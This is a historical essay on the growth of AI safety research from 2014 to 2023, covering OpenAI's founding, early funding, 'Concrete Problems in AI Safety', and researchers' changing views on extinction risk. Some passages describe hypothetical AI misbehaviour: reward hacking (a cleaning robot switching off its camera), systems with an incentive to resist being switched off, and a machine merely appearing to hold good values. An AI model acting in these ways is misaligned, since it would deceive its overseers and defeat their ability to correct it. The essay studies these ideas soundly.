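One of the smaller grants paid for some of the evidence about researchers' opinions. Katja Grace's project AI Impacts received $49,310, which together with another small grant was enough to employ a part-time researcher until September 2016 (Grace, 2015, *New funding for AI Impacts*). Grace's first survey of machine learning researchers took place during that period.

### Musk and the founding of OpenAI

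On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk to say he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that in that case "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later Altman proposed a founding group of seven to ten people, with safety as "a first-class requirement" and a governing board of five that would include Musk and Bill Gates. The May email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and is the first in the collection *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

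Neither Altman nor Musk did AI research. Two outsiders who believed the technology was dangerous had decided to start another laboratory to build it.

OpenAI's founders then needed a lot of money to hire practitioners. Altman wanted the non-profit to offer pay like a start-up's. In December 2015, just before the launch, he warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join, and asked if he could raise each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, according to emails quoted by The Verge Today (2024). Both OpenAI and DeepMind expected pay to influence where these researchers chose to work.

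Conn reported that OpenAI was launched "to the tune of $1 billion", but it raised far less as a non-profit. By its own account in Fortune (2024), it received under $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from other donors, so Musk gave less than a third of the total. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) puts his donations at $38 million.

Musk's name may have mattered to OpenAI as much as his money. When his lawsuit came to trial in 2026, co-founder Greg Brockman agreed under questioning that Musk had helped recruit top researchers, that his involvement gave the organization credibility, and that some candidates were drawn by the chance to work with him (Wang 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). This is good evidence because Brockman was a defendant and had reason to play down Musk's contribution.

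Musk and Brockman disagreed about who recruited Ilya Sutskever, the most important hire, who left Google to join OpenAI. Musk testified that he had played a central part. Brockman said that Sutskever kept committing and then wavering, and that he got a yes from Sutskever by text message shortly before the announcement, according to Local News Matters. Both accounts could be true if Musk attracted Sutskever and Brockman secured his agreement. Sutskever testified that he had admired Musk early on as an entrepreneur, Fortune (2026) reported. In these accounts, Musk's fame as a builder of companies attracted the recruits, and nobody says that his warnings about AI persuaded them.

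Musk's lack of technical knowledge became a problem once people were working with him. Brockman testified that Musk called a predecessor of ChatGPT "stupid" and told its developers that children on the internet could do better, according to Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk's Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026). He also said that Musk had belittled one researcher so badly that the man nearly left the field. Another OpenAI employee testified that Musk called him a "jackass" when he challenged Musk over AI safety, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Both witnesses were on the opposing side of a bitter lawsuit with Musk, but practitioners had been making the same complaint about him since 2014. The jury decided the case in OpenAI's favour, and Musk said he would appeal.

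In an email that OpenAI later published, Altman proposed a bylaw requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, and said that researchers' contracts would refer to it. But Farquhar estimated that by the end of 2016 OpenAI's safety research amounted to the work of only about one full-time person, give or take half. Musk's money and name were probably decisive in creating OpenAI in the form it took, but they did very little in those first years to increase the number of people working on safety.

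### Work that started before the famous warnings

When Google bought DeepMind at the start of 2014, DeepMind's founders made it a condition of the sale that Google set up an ethics board to oversee the safety of the technology, and Google agreed. The Center for Journalism Ethics' *Do data robots need their own set of ethics?* called this the most striking part of the deal. The sale came about three months before Hawking's article and also preceded Musk's remark about the demon, so neither can have prompted the condition.

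What the board achieved is unknown. It first met in early 2016, but by October 2017 Google had still not said who was on it or what they discussed, according to Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017). The ethics unit that DeepMind announced that month was a separate body. The condition is therefore good evidence of what the founders believed in January 2014, but not evidence that anyone's work became safer.

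DeepMind's safety team came later and was more visible. Farquhar estimated that it had three to four full-time researchers at the end of 2016, most of whom had only just arrived, and thought it was probably the second largest technical group after MIRI, which had seven research fellows. He also mentions that several key researchers had moved to DeepMind and OpenAI from MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and Bostrom's institute. Some of the companies' first safety staff therefore came from organisations that had been warning about AI risk, rather than being machine learning researchers who had changed direction.

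Open Philanthropy also began looking into AI risk before the famous warnings. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) cites notes of conversations with Jaan Tallinn in 2011, with Russell and the machine learning researcher Tom Mitchell in February 2014, and with Dietterich that April. The staff already knew the argument and wanted to find out why mainstream computer scientists had paid it so little attention. They stopped this inquiry when they heard about the Puerto Rico meeting, and attended that instead.

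The funders weren't sure what researchers had meant by signing the open letter, but decided it didn't matter much. If the signatories really supported research on losing control of advanced AI, that was a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they had signed without thinking about it, the people best placed to examine the question were failing to do so, which was also a reason to pay for the work. The second point is a fair argument for hiring someone to look, but it isn't evidence that they would find a real danger. A funder who reasons this way will end up more concerned whatever the experts think.

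Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area in 2016, and its giving rose considerably from then on, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. That August, Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, funded mainly by about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy. The centre's purpose was to work on badly specified objectives, a problem he had described for Edge.

The famous outsiders had a smaller part in this. Russell had chaired a panel on the subject in 2013, and his main funder was already asking him about it before Hawking's article appeared. Musk's programme did give him its largest research project grant, $342,727, a year before the centre opened, which may have helped him show that there was work to do. Bostrom's influence is harder to discount. GiveWell's staff recommended *Superintelligence* to anyone wanting to understand the risk, though they did not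 endorse all its arguments. They seem to have needed his reasoning, or similar reasoning, much more than Musk's and Hawking's fame.

### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016, did more than any other paper to present safety as ordinary machine learning. Three of its six authors, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané, worked at Google Brain. John Schulman was at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley. The paper is about accidents, which it defines as unintended harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. It illustrates five kinds with an imaginary cleaning robot.

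| Problem | What could go wrong with the robot |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room |
| Reward hacking | Rewarded for seeing no mess, it switches off its camera |
| Scalable oversight | It can't ask its owner about every object, so it may throw away a phone along with the sweet wrappers |
| Safe exploration | While trying out new ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket |
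| Distributional shift | It learned to clean in offices, and its habits are dangerous in a factory |

In the first two cases the designer has written down the wrong objective. In the third the objective is right, but checking whether the robot meets it takes too much of a person's time. In the last two the robot has a good objective and still does harm, either while learning or because what it learned doesn't apply in a new place.

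An example shows why the first problem is hard. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for carrying a box across a room and loses a point for each second it spends moving. The direct route takes three seconds and breaks a vase, for a score of 7. A detour takes five seconds and scores 5, so the robot breaks the vase. Its designer can't list every object that might be in the way, so she subtracts 3 points for each object the robot disturbs, including the box. The direct route now disturbs two objects and scores 1, while the detour disturbs one and scores 2, so the robot takes the detour. But if she is more cautious and subtracts 6 points per object, the detour scores −1, and the robot does best by standing still, which scores 0.

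This is a smaller version of the problem in Russell's wheat and forest example, set in a living room. A researcher could start work on it that week with a simulated robot.

Amodei and his co-authors deliberately left superintelligence out of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016). They wrote in the introduction that public discussion of accidents had focused on extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent machine with a badly specified objective. They thought accidents could be discussed productively without these scenarios, and that including them could make the discussion speculative and imprecise, as critics had complained. This seems to be a response to the outsiders' warnings, or at least to the reputation those warnings had given the subject. Farquhar saw similar caution in public outreach. He wrote in early 2017 that there was little outreach on AI safety, largely because every organisation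 was "stepping carefully" to avoid framing the issue badly.

There is some evidence that people in the field believed loud warnings could hurt them, but it is less clear whether the warnings had done so. Researchers were already sceptical of the extreme scenarios in 2009, and a careful author would have avoided them in 2016 even without Musk's warnings.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" grew partly out of the attention and money that the warnings had helped to bring. Three of its six authors had some connection to the grant programme that Musk started. Christiano had a $50,000 grant from it, Steinhardt had $88,050 for a summer school, and Amodei had helped Open Philanthropy review the applications. By August 2015 Amodei and Steinhardt, as scientific advisers to Open Philanthropy, were already recommending research on how machines could learn values, detect their own uncertainty and cope with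 a change of surroundings. These topics overlap a good deal with the list in the paper, which was published ten months later.

*Concrete Problems* probably drew on a small network of people and funders that had formed around the outsiders' question, and was written for colleagues who disliked how the outsiders had put it. Andrew Ng had said in 2015 that he didn't know how to work on the problem productively. The paper gave him a fair answer for ordinary accidents. It did not show that solving those problems would be enough to make a machine much cleverer than its designers safe, since such a machine might find ways around a penalty that stops a cleaning robot.

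### How small the field was

Farquhar's estimates are the best yearly record of money for these years. The figures are in millions of dollars.

| Year | All safety work | Technical work in companies | Technical work in universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 2015 | 3.28 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 2016 | 6.56 | 1.60 | 1.22 |
| 2017 (forecast) | 10.5 | 2.10 | 1.48 |

Spending nearly quadrupled in two years, but the number of people working on safety grew less. Farquhar did not have the companies' accounts, so he guessed how much time their researchers spent on safety and assumed each researcher cost $300,000. A researcher who left a poorly funded non-profit for OpenAI could therefore add ten times as much to the spending total while doing the same work. He called his figures for 2017 a very loose guess.

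He assumed that recipients of the 2015 grants spent 37 per cent of the money in 2016, which would be about $2.5 million of the listed $6.7 million. A few of the grants, such as those on weapons and employment, fall outside what he counted, so the programme probably accounted for around a third of all safety spending in 2016. Musk had provided about five-sixths of the programme's money.

These sums were tiny compared with spending on AI as a whole. *Funding of AI Research*, by AI Impacts, estimates that the US National Science Foundation spent $194.9 million in 2016 on the part of computer science that includes AI. Worldwide safety spending of $6.56 million was equal to 3.4 per cent of that amount. It was equal to 0.13 per cent of the roughly $5 billion that investors put into AI start-ups that year, a provisional figure also from AI Impacts. Neither comparison is quite fair, since the first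 leaves out companies and other countries and the second includes money spent on sales staff and offices, but together they suggest that safety's share was well under 1 per cent.

A count of people gives a similar result. At the end of 2016 MIRI had seven research fellows, DeepMind had three or four safety researchers, and OpenAI and Google Brain had between 0.5 and 1.5 each. The total of 11 to 14 is less than 1 per cent of the number of conference authors Grace's team contacted that year, which was 1,634. If each of the 32 research grants also supported one full-time person, a generous assumption, the figure would still be under 3 per cent. Almost half of those who answered the team's question about safety research wanted more of it, but most of them evidently expected other people to do the research.

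Publications are harder to count because the total depends on what qualifies as safety research. By the end of 2016 there was enough work on AI alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, for someone to start an annual review of the year's papers. Farquhar left out research on verification, control and transparency by people who did not think of themselves as working on AI safety, because he could not easily judge its relevance or find its budget. He included Percy Liang's project on detecting when a learning system is about to fail because the Future of Life Institute had paid for it. He would probably have left out the same work if another group had done it with a National Science Foundation grant.

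## Researchers who later changed their minds, and those who did not

In the spring of 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began warning that advanced AI could drive humanity extinct. Five years earlier, both had said people should worry about other things. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award (computing's equivalent of the Nobel Prize) with them, did not join in. All three had spent decades on neural networks and were looking at the same new chatbots, so ignorance of how the systems worked can't explain their disagreement.

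A researcher's account of changing their mind is stronger evidence if someone recorded the earlier opinion at the time, because people often misremember what they used to think and are even less reliable about why they stopped thinking it. Martin Ford recorded such opinions in *Architects of Intelligence* (2018). He interviewed 23 of the best-known people in the field between February and August 2018, discussed superintelligence with nearly all of them, and let them revise the text before publication.

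### Hinton and the date

Ford asked Hinton when a machine might keep up a two-hour conversation as well as a person. Hinton saw a reasonable probability of this happening in 10 to 100 years, and a very small one before the end of the next decade. He thought global nuclear war and a disgruntled graduate student making a lethal, very contagious virus in a biology laboratory were both much bigger existential threats than AI. He said people should worry about those, "not ultra-intelligent systems".

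Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023. He told the New York Times, in remarks that DW reprinted, that a few people had believed machines could become smarter than humans, but that he and most others had thought this was a long way off. Progress had gone far beyond what he expected, according to WHDH's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's dangers*. Until 2022, he had assumed that companies' language systems would remain inferior to people, according to Popular Science's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*.

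In a talk at Cambridge that May, Hinton also argued that a machine has better hardware than a brain, even if both work on the same principles, because it calculates exactly and can pass what it has learned directly to other machines. People have to use speech, which carries about 39 bits a second. A small network might have a billion adjustable connections, each stored as 16 bits. Reading them aloud at that speed would take 13 years, whereas an office link of 10 gigabits a second could send them in under two seconds.

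He already had most of this argument in 2018. He told Ford that one person can't give another the connection strengths in their brain, and that very advanced AI would consist of communities of systems that share what they learn. He drew no alarming conclusion from it then. The new factor in 2023 was how well the systems worked, which supports his own account of why he changed his mind.

His memory of his earlier view is also fairly accurate. In 2023 he recalled thinking that it was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". In 2018, answering a slightly different question, he had given a range that started at ten years. His recollection leaves out the early end of that range, which makes his surprise look a little bigger than it was.

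By January 2024 he was apparently certain that everything would go terribly wrong, and soon, according to Rivka Galchen's *Are We Doomed?* (2024), which describes a cheerful lecture he gave to students in Chicago.

### Bengio and the two halves of the argument

Bengio is an even better example, because Ford asked him directly about the warnings from Musk and Hawking. "I'm not concerned about these things", he answered, though he thought it was fine for some people to study the question. He said the scenarios did not fit how researchers built AI and called them "science fiction". He thought they might be distracting people from killer robots, political advertising and biased data. By then he had signed both the 2015 open letter and the Asilomar principles, which mention existential risks, but his signatures did not mean he was alarmed.

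In August 2023 Bengio, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, described how his opinion had changed. He added some details that autumn in an interview, Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*. Together they give this sequence:

- **About 2013.** He first came across the idea. One of his master's students, David Krueger, was already very concerned about it, but Bengio did not pay much attention.
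- **2019.** He read a draft of Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*. He understood the argument "intellectually", but thought it would matter only in the distant future.
- **Winter 2022–23.** He tried to make ChatGPT fail, and succeeded. Within a month or two he was more impressed by how rarely it did.
- **Spring 2023.** GPT-4 was visibly better at reasoning, although its makers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power, training and data. Bengio had been working for two years on a method for deliberate reasoning, the ability he thought was still missing. He cut his estimate for human-level AI from "decades to centuries" to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence.
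- **Afterwards.** He read more safety research and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

In the interview he compared this to adding one and one. Russell had persuaded him that a machine smarter than people would be hard to control, and because of ChatGPT he came to think one might come soon. He had accepted Russell's point for about four years without being alarmed by it.

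That helps explain why the same chatbots changed some researchers' minds and not others'. By 2019 Bengio thought that AI was dangerous but remote, a view that a person has to reconsider when AI stops looking remote. LeCun, who had argued since 2015 that machines would lack destructive drives, mostly thought that even very capable machines would be safe, and someone who believes that can watch them improve and see no reason to worry.

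Bengio's new estimate may also turn out to be wrong. It puts human-level AI between 2028 and 2043, so nobody can check it yet.

Neither man gives the famous outsiders much credit or blame. Hinton refers to "a few people" without naming them. Bengio's essay mentions Russell, Hinton and Allan Dafoe, and thanks Krueger, but leaves out Musk, Hawking, Gates and Bostrom. They may still have influenced him, since he first met the idea at about the time they began to speak, and someone can absorb an idea from the newspapers without remembering it. A scientist also has some reason to prefer to say that evidence changed his mind, rather than celebrities. Bengio writes that ridiculing other people's views as science fiction is incompatible with an open mind, but doesn't mention that he had used the term himself when Ford asked him about Musk and Hawking.

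His recollections have small inconsistencies. The essay gives his old estimate as decades to centuries, but a few months later he agreed with an interviewer who put it at 20 to 100 years. The essay also says he used to find existential concerns "worthy of attention", if distant, which is less dismissive than what he told Ford. Both could be true, since he read Russell's book after that interview. But someone who read only the essay would think he had been more open to these concerns in 2018 than he was.

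Bengio warned that his own thinking was probably still biased. The obvious bias would have been against his new opinion, which made his life's work look harmful. TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* quotes him comparing the change of mind to learning that you have been building a bomb. In June 2023 he wrote in *FAQ on catastrophic AI risks* (Bengio, 2023) that he would really like to be convinced there was no need to worry. But the change also brought him a new public role, including leading an international report on AI risks, which would have made it awkward to change back. He was still speaking about catastrophic risk in April 2025, at the TED conference (Bengio, 2025, *Transcript of The Catastrophic Risks of AI*).

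### The extinction statement of May 2023

That May, hundreds of AI researchers and public figures signed a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to Obsolete, Hinton and Bengio were the lead signatories, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI and the heads of other leading AI companies.

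In 2018 Hinton said people should worry about nuclear war and an engineered virus instead of AI. In 2023 he signed a statement that ranked AI alongside both. Bengio's views changed at least as much. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind, changed his less, since he was already telling colleagues in 2015 to prepare for advanced AI.

LeCun and Andrew Ng did not sign. Both had publicly disputed the danger for years, whereas Hinton and Bengio had never published a rebuttal. Perhaps it is harder to change your mind after you have become known for an opinion, or perhaps LeCun and Ng had thought about the question more and had better reasons. Four people are too few to decide between these explanations.

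Signing this statement is stronger evidence of concern about AI risk than signing the 2015 letter, which hardly anyone in the field could have refused. A researcher who thought extinction by AI was a fantasy would have had to decline to sign the statement. But the statement gives no probability, and someone who put the risk at one in a thousand could reasonably call it a global priority. The company heads also had more than one reason to sign. Bengio thought many people in the companies were well aware of the danger and were betting that they could build machines both powerful and safe, and he pointed out that success might make them "super, super rich".

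### LeCun, Ng and Etzioni

All three critics spoke to Ford in 2018, and all three were still using their old arguments. LeCun had improved his.

LeCun said that the desire to take over the world is correlated "with testosterone" rather than with intelligence. Ford pointed out that Bostrom's machine has no such desire and does harm only by pursuing a goal that someone gave it. LeCun found it unrealistic that people clever enough to build such a machine would tell it to make as many paper clips as possible. He added that humans are born with a few instincts and learn most of their values. Parents know how to teach children right from wrong, he said, and engineers could train machines in the same way.

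This is better than what he said in 2015, because it responds to Russell. If a machine can learn values, nobody has to write them all down in advance. But the people training it see only how it behaves, and can't easily tell whether it has learned good values or just how to appear to have them. Parents also start with a child who has human instincts, and if they fail, one badly raised adult can usually do only limited damage.

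LeCun also rejected the idea of a sudden intelligence explosion. He said that every physical process runs into friction and eventually levels off. The simplest equation for such growth is d*I*/d*t* = *cI*(1 − *I*/*K*), where *I* is the machine's capability, *c* is a constant and *K* is the ceiling. When capability is 1 per cent of the ceiling, it grows 99 per cent as fast as it would with no ceiling. At half the ceiling, it grows half as fast. LeCun was probably right that growth must slow down, but nobody can tell from the early part of the curve when it will, and he gave Ford no reason to think that the ceiling is close to human ability.

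He also compared safety research to worrying about brakes and seat belts before anyone has invented the car engine, which he considered much harder to invent. This objection to the urgency of safety research depends on safety turning out to be the easy part, and Russell's central argument was that it might not be.

He "completely and absolutely" disagreed with Musk, with whom he had talked several times. He wondered whether Musk, who wanted to save humanity, needed another threat to save it from. Still, he thought Musk was genuinely worried.

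Ng repeated the comparison with Mars almost word for word. He again said that hype about "evil AI killer robots" was distracting leaders from job losses, and he dismissed predictions of runaway growth as naive extrapolation.

Oren Etzioni had softened a little, or at least he put it more gently. He was "not dismissing it out of hand", and thought it was great for a small number of philosophers and mathematicians to study the existential threat. He did not think it was a main concern or that much could be done about it yet. He called the alignment problem "just a technical problem". Russell would have agreed that it was a technical problem but objected to the word "just". Etzioni again argued that intelligence and autonomy are separate, using the calculator and AlphaGo as examples. He added that autonomy is often the frightening part, and that society can choose how much of it to give AI systems.

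Unlike the others, Etzioni said what would show that general AI was getting closer. He listed three "canaries in the coal mine":

1. a single program that can handle very different tasks, such as language, vision, board games and crossing a street;
2. a program that can learn from one example;
3. a robot that can make a physical copy of itself.

DeepMind partly achieved the first of these within four years. In 2022 it described Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. Gato could not do everything on Etzioni's list, and nobody had built a robot that copies itself. But his list is more useful than a comparison with Mars, because he has committed to taking notice when something on it happens.

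These interviews show that the three had held their positions through the years of the famous warnings. But the interviews took place more than four years before ChatGPT, so they do not show how the three responded to the systems that changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds.

### Vael Gates's interviews

Hinton and Bengio are atypical researchers. The best testimony from ordinary ones comes from interviews that Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, conducted with 97 people in February and March 2022. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, 92 of them were randomly selected from researchers who had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences in 2021. The other five were recommended. Vael Gates (2022) described the early results in a talk that June, when the count was 86.

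The invitation offered payment and did not mention safety, but very few people replied. Vael Gates thought the low response rate had biased the sample towards friendly people. The typical interviewee was a man of about 30, and doctoral students were the largest group. Many of these students would still have been undergraduates when Musk compared developing AI to summoning a demon in 2014.

The conversations lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and Vael Gates argued back. Gates asked people what they thought of the claim that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Of the 95 who responded, 55 (58 per cent) accepted the claim at some point. But 58 people rejected it at some point, so at least 18 did both, and at most 37 (39 per cent) accepted it without ever rejecting it.

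People who rejected the claim gave several reasons:

- Engineers will solve the problem in the normal course of making AI work.
- They will test systems before releasing them.
- Nobody will design the objective in such a dangerous way.
- Perfect alignment is not necessary.
- Humans don't share each other's values either, and society copes.

Most of these objections closely resemble those made from 2014 to 2017. The first is similar to Rodney Brooks's argument from gradual change, and Bostrom had tried to answer the one about testing with his idea of the treacherous turn. Vael Gates replied to the last one that most people have little power and that humans are much more alike than a human and a machine would be.

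Vael Gates also asked researchers whether such systems would have an incentive to stop people from switching them off. In the June talk, Gates said that researchers had been much less willing to agree with this claim than with the first. In the final count, 55 of 91 accepted it, or 60 per cent, slightly more than for the first. The count may not show how reluctantly people agreed, but Gates's memory of 86 conversations could also have been wrong, even a few months later.

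About 76 per cent of the interviewees had heard of AI safety, but only 41 per cent had heard of AI alignment, the narrower term for the problem they had just discussed. Thirty of the 55 who accepted the first claim had not heard of alignment. Eight years after *Superintelligence*, a randomly chosen conference author could easily find the central argument convincing without knowing that a field was devoted to it, though some may have known the idea under another name.

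Vael Gates did not ask about celebrities, so the interviews give only hints of how researchers reacted to them. Six people mentioned paper clips, which suggests that Bostrom's example had reached them. Many were frustrated with the public's idea of AI and told Gates that this was not a Terminator situation. In *Interview with cvgig* (2022), a computational neuroscientist brought up Musk unprompted. Asked whether bigger versions of current systems might lead to general AI, the neuroscientist said that people like Musk talk that way because they are pouring money in and things keep happening. About 15 minutes later, Gates raised the claim about systems that fail to do what their designers intended, and the neuroscientist replied, "Oh, I completely agree." The neuroscientist distrusted Musk on AI but accepted much of the argument that Musk was famous for promoting.

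About five months later, Vael Gates wrote to 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Forty-two said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new in their work. None of the 13 people who had shown some interest in safety research during the interviews reported doing anything new. Some people may have answered partly out of politeness, there was no comparison group, and one person did most of the sorting of transcripts into categories. Still, if even half of those 42 were right, an hour of argument with a stranger changed some researchers' opinions.

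### Did the early warnings prepare the ground or delay acceptance?

On one reading, the outsiders made the changes of mind in 2023 possible. When Bengio became alarmed, he had known the argument for ten years and had a body of safety research to read. Bostrom told Ford in 2018 that the subject had far more talent and money than four years earlier. Bengio's first public step was to sign a letter in March 2023 asking for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, which had distributed Musk's $10 million in 2015, published the letter.

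This reading is plausible for money and institutions but weaker for opinions. The two people Bengio remembers learning from were Krueger, who was his student, and Russell, who had been thinking about the problem before Musk or Hawking gave their well-known warnings.

The opposite reading is that Musk and Hawking made the subject embarrassing, so researchers did not take it seriously until people like Hinton did. Bengio's reference to science fiction and the irritation with the Terminator both fit this. Even Bostrom had doubts about Musk's style. When Ford asked him whether Musk's claim that superintelligence was a bigger threat than North Korea could make things worse, Bostrom said it could if it encouraged an arms race in which nobody listened to calls for caution. He was talking about governments, though, not researchers.

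If the famous names had put researchers off, those who heard a name in Ford's question should have been more dismissive. He did not plan this as an experiment, but his wording varied:

| Researcher | Whom Ford mentioned | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Musk and Hawking | Science fiction, but fine for some people to study |
| LeCun | Bostrom | Unrealistic, and training would solve it |
| Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT | Bostrom | Reasonable to think about, but other risks are more urgent |
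| Ng | Nobody | Like overpopulation on Mars |
| Etzioni | Nobody | Worth a few people's time, but not a main concern |

The answers show no pattern based on whether Ford named the people giving the warnings. Ng was as dismissive as anyone although Ford named no one to him, and Tenenbaum was fairly sympathetic when Ford mentioned Bostrom. Five people are too few to settle the question, and all of them already knew who had been giving the warnings.

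The dates are stronger evidence against the idea that researchers were only waiting for a respected colleague to warn them. Bengio read Russell's book in 2019, understood the argument and carried on with his work. There is also little sign that Hinton and Bengio frightened their colleagues once they spoke out. In Katja Grace's survey of October 2023, five months after the extinction statement, researchers' average estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was lower than it had been in 2022.

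Bengio had the impression that his colleagues were changing their minds. He told Obsolete that perhaps 0.1 per cent of the machine learning community used to pay attention to existential risk, and that it might now be 5 per cent. He laughed as he said it and can't have meant the figures exactly. But in 2016, 39 per cent of the researchers who answered Grace's question had already called Russell's problem very important or among the most important in the field. Although Bengio had worked among these researchers for decades, he seems to have badly underestimated how many of them took the problem seriously.
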